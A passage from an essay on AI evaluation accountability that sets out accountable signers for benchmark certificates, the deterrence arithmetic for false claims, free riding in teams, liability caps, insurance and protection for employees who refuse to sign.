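The third arrangement keeps the supporting certificates and makes one person responsible for how they fit together. The construction industry uses it for specialised work. Under a rule published by the Missouri Secretary of State, an engineer can specify how a sprinkler system must perform and leave the layout to a certified technician, but must then review and approve the technician's drawings. A standard contract quoted in *Design Delegation*, from the contractors' trade association AGC, requires a builder who designs a component to have its own licensed designer seal the design. The owner must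 specify the performance criteria, and the builder is not responsible if those criteria are inadequate.

For Assistant A, the accountable signer might be the executive in charge of releases. Her certificate could read:

> I have compared the four supporting certificates, and they all refer to the same weights, edition of test T and settings. I had test T re-run on the product now on sale, and I know of no result that contradicts the 1.2%. I answer for everything in this claim that no team has certified, except whether customers' requests resemble those in test T.

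The last sentence is based on the best feature of Missouri's old law, which made the signer responsible for every gap she did not openly disclaim. If all four teams avoid a question, the certificate's signer has to find the answer or tell readers that nobody knows it.

The signer does not need to repeat the teams' work, but she must understand it and have time to question them. Gillum was also right that responsibility should come with authority. If the signer cannot delay a release until the data team answers her questions, she has to sign without knowing whether the answers are good.

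That authority normally does not extend beyond the company. Reynolds argues that neither developers nor deployers can see the whole chain. A developer can identify the exact model, provide the test items and settings, report known failures and say which changes would invalidate a result. Only the deployer knows what requests its users make, how its staff review the answers, and whether a mistake reached a client. The developer therefore needs to tell the deployer about changes to the model, and the deployer needs to report failures in use. If nobody can supply the evidence for part of a claim, Reynolds treats the missing owner as a defect in the claim.

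When one company builds on another's model, as Company B did with its tool for sorting emergency calls, each company should have its own accountable signer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes something close to this for regulated businesses that use AI. The business would keep the main responsibility, but its suppliers would also have duties that matched their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is partly because suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, and because some risks appear only when somebody combines the parts.

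Small companies may struggle to get a supplier's signature. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could complain only through an online form. A company in that position is unlikely to get a signed statement about training data unless the law entitles it to one.

### When a lie pays, and when a check does

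A penalty deters a deliberate lie if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the company is caught and has to pay, *F* is what it then pays, and *G* is what it gains from the lie. Suppose a flattering score would earn Assistant A's developer an extra $5 million, and a false certificate would cost it $40 million. Lying is a bad bet if *p* is above 12.5%.

To penalize a false certificate, the authorities must detect it and then prove their case. If they detect 30% of false certificates and win half of those cases, *p* is 15% and the expected penalty is $6 million, which is enough to deter lying. If the law requires proof that the signer knew the truth, and the authorities win only a fifth of the cases, the expected penalty falls to $2.4 million, which is less than the signer gains by lying.

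Some current penalties are too small to deter lying even if detection is certain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation cannot by itself deter a single lie worth $5 million. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with $3 million in the bank may treat a $40 million penalty as a $3 million one.

The formula applies to people who know they are lying. Andy Dunks at Fujitsu and Gillum in Kansas City seem to have signed without finding out whether their statements were true, and penalties give signers like them a reason to check.

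Suppose that a false certificate is sure to come to light and cost $40 million. A further search for leaked test items costs $1.5 million and would cut the chance of a false certificate by ten percentage points, say from 20% to 10%. The search is worth

0.10 × $40 million = $4 million

and the company should plainly pay for it. But if the four teams split the loss equally, the data team bears $10 million of it. The search then saves that team only $1 million and costs it $1.5 million, so it skips the search. It would have to bear more than 37.5% of the loss before the search was worth its while, and no more than two teams can bear that much.

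Weak enforcement has the same effect on the company as a whole. If only 30% of false certificates cost the company anything, the search saves $1.2 million on average, which is too little to justify it even for a company with a single budget.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström 1982) showed that an outsider can solve this kind of free riding by administering payments that do not add up to the team's actual gain or loss. Under such a scheme, each of the four teams here would owe the full $40 million. Each would then value the search at $4 million, and one of them would have good reason to carry it out.

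In practice no team has $40 million. If the teams could pay, the outsider would collect $160 million for a $40 million loss and would profit from false certificates. The scheme also assumes that people do not mind risk, and Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that it does not work in general if they do. He considered a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the team fails. It works in more situations than other schemes whose payments balance, but few engineers would agree to work under it.

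Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, offer a more practical solution, which is to make one person responsible. In their model, a manager sees only whether a project succeeded, and does not want to punish anyone who was not to blame. If the whole team is responsible and the project fails, she cannot tell who should have taken the lead, so she punishes nobody. The members foresee this and do too little. A person who is solely responsible has a reason to get help from the others. But this works only if the manager cannot blame anybody else. If she can, the appointment changes nothing, and responsibility is again spread across the team.

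This is a good argument for one signer for the joins instead of a committee. It does not justify excusing a careless data team, because a developer that keeps evaluation records and supporting certificates can see more than the manager in the model and can often tell whose statement was false. The data team should therefore answer for its own search, and the accountable signer alone should answer for comparing that search with the test. The model also assumes that colleagues are willing to help when the leader asks, which a company cannot take for granted a week before a launch.

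### Who should pay

The simplest remedy is to make the company liable for the whole loss and let it discipline its own staff. The company then values the search at the full $4 million and can order it, regardless of how it divides its budget. Injured people and buyers do not have to work out which team made the mistake. This should be the starting point, but it fails if the company is insolvent, as PIP was, or if its managers dismiss a junior employee and change nothing else.

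Personal duties can reach the managers too. Making them pay compensation makes little sense, since hardly any employee could pay even 1% of $40 million. The engineer's seal suggests putting their professional licences at risk instead. *Engineer Who Placed His Seal On Allegedly Defective Design Plans*, a note by the law firm Hinshaw, describes a case in which a building's owner could not sue the engineer personally because the owner's contract was with the engineer's company. The firm notes that courts in some other states allow such claims. Where they do not, an engineer who seals bad plans may lose his licence without owing the owner anything.

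A similar rule for AI would require the accountable signer to make the checks she describes, and would bar her from signing again if she did not. But AI has no equivalent of Missouri's licensing board to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting outside auditors and creating a body that could revoke their accreditation. Such a body could also keep a register of companies' own signers.

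Strict liability up to a fixed cap is a compromise for plain factual statements such as "12 of 1,000", but the cap must not be too low. With a $10 million cap, searching for leaked items would save the developer only $1 million, so the developer would skip it. In this example, the cap has to be above $15 million.

Insurance ensures that there is money to pay. If the chance of a false certificate is 20%, a fair premium for $40 million of cover is $8 million, and the search for leaks would reduce it to $4 million. If the insurer can verify the search, it will offer the lower premium, and the developer will spend $1.5 million on the search to get it. Otherwise, the insurer must charge everybody the same, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to search. The insurer can restore the incentive by making the developer pay the first part of any loss, but here that part would have to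 exceed $15 million.

Insurance for these risks may be hard to get. Insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide those requests quickly and to require leading AI developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

Protecting employees who refuse to sign would have very few drawbacks. Phil Budd of Fujitsu declined to certify that a branch's terminals were in full working order, but the prosecution went ahead with other evidence. Widder and Nafus describe a quieter refusal. A client wanted software to track garment workers' movements, and an engineer saw in the client's videos that people were working from six in the morning until nine at night. She and her colleagues gave the project a low priority until the client went away. That was probably a good outcome, but they left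 no formal objection for others to read.

Quietly refusing to sign a certificate would achieve nothing, because a manager could find someone more willing. A company should therefore have to record each refusal and its reasons, and show them to the accountable signer and the board. If another person signs instead, the company should tell outside auditors why, and the employee who refused should keep the same job and pay. These rules would not catch mistakes that nobody suspects, but they would help when somebody already has doubts, which is when errors are easiest to catch.

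### Scapegoats, evasive wording and evaluators who decline

A named signer can become a scapegoat. *Receiving credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) cites evidence that people can shift blame for a bad decision by delegating it. In the paper's experiments, people received larger rewards for a fair decision when they made it themselves than when a delegate made it. A chief executive could exploit both tendencies by announcing good results in person and leaving a junior manager to sign the certificates.

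The best protection is to require that whoever signs for the whole claim has the power to stop a release. The company should also remain liable whatever happens to the signer, so that it cannot reduce its liability by dismissing her. She would still sometimes take the blame for a lie that a colleague told her. If she made the checks she described and had no reason to doubt the colleague, she should keep her right to sign.

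Teams may also protect themselves by writing as little as possible. Fujitsu's template let people sign impressive sentences that meant almost nothing, and lawyers could also produce a template full of disclaimers. If the accountable signer has to answer for whatever the teams' statements leave out, she has a strong reason to send such statements back. She can still disclaim those gaps, but then the buyer will at least see a long list of exceptions.

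An average can hide changes in which requests a model answers. "The rate was still 1.2% after the update" could be true even if the model now refuses the twelve requests it used to answer and answers twelve others, some of them much more dangerous. Reynolds discusses tests in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's overall score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. A supporting certificate should therefore come with the result for each request, at least for the accountable signer and any auditor.

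Outside evaluators can also refuse the work, as the rating agencies did when Congress exposed them to liability as experts. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to run test T and has a 3% chance of making a serious mistake. If it could owe the full $40 million, its expected loss is $1.2 million, more than twice its fee. A sensible evaluator would decline or charge far more, so only reckless or insolvent evaluators would still take the job for $500,000.

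Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. One way to do this would be to cap the evaluator's liability. If the cap were ten times its fee, the evaluator's expected loss would be $150,000, which it could insure against or add to its price. The developer would remain liable for the other $35 million.
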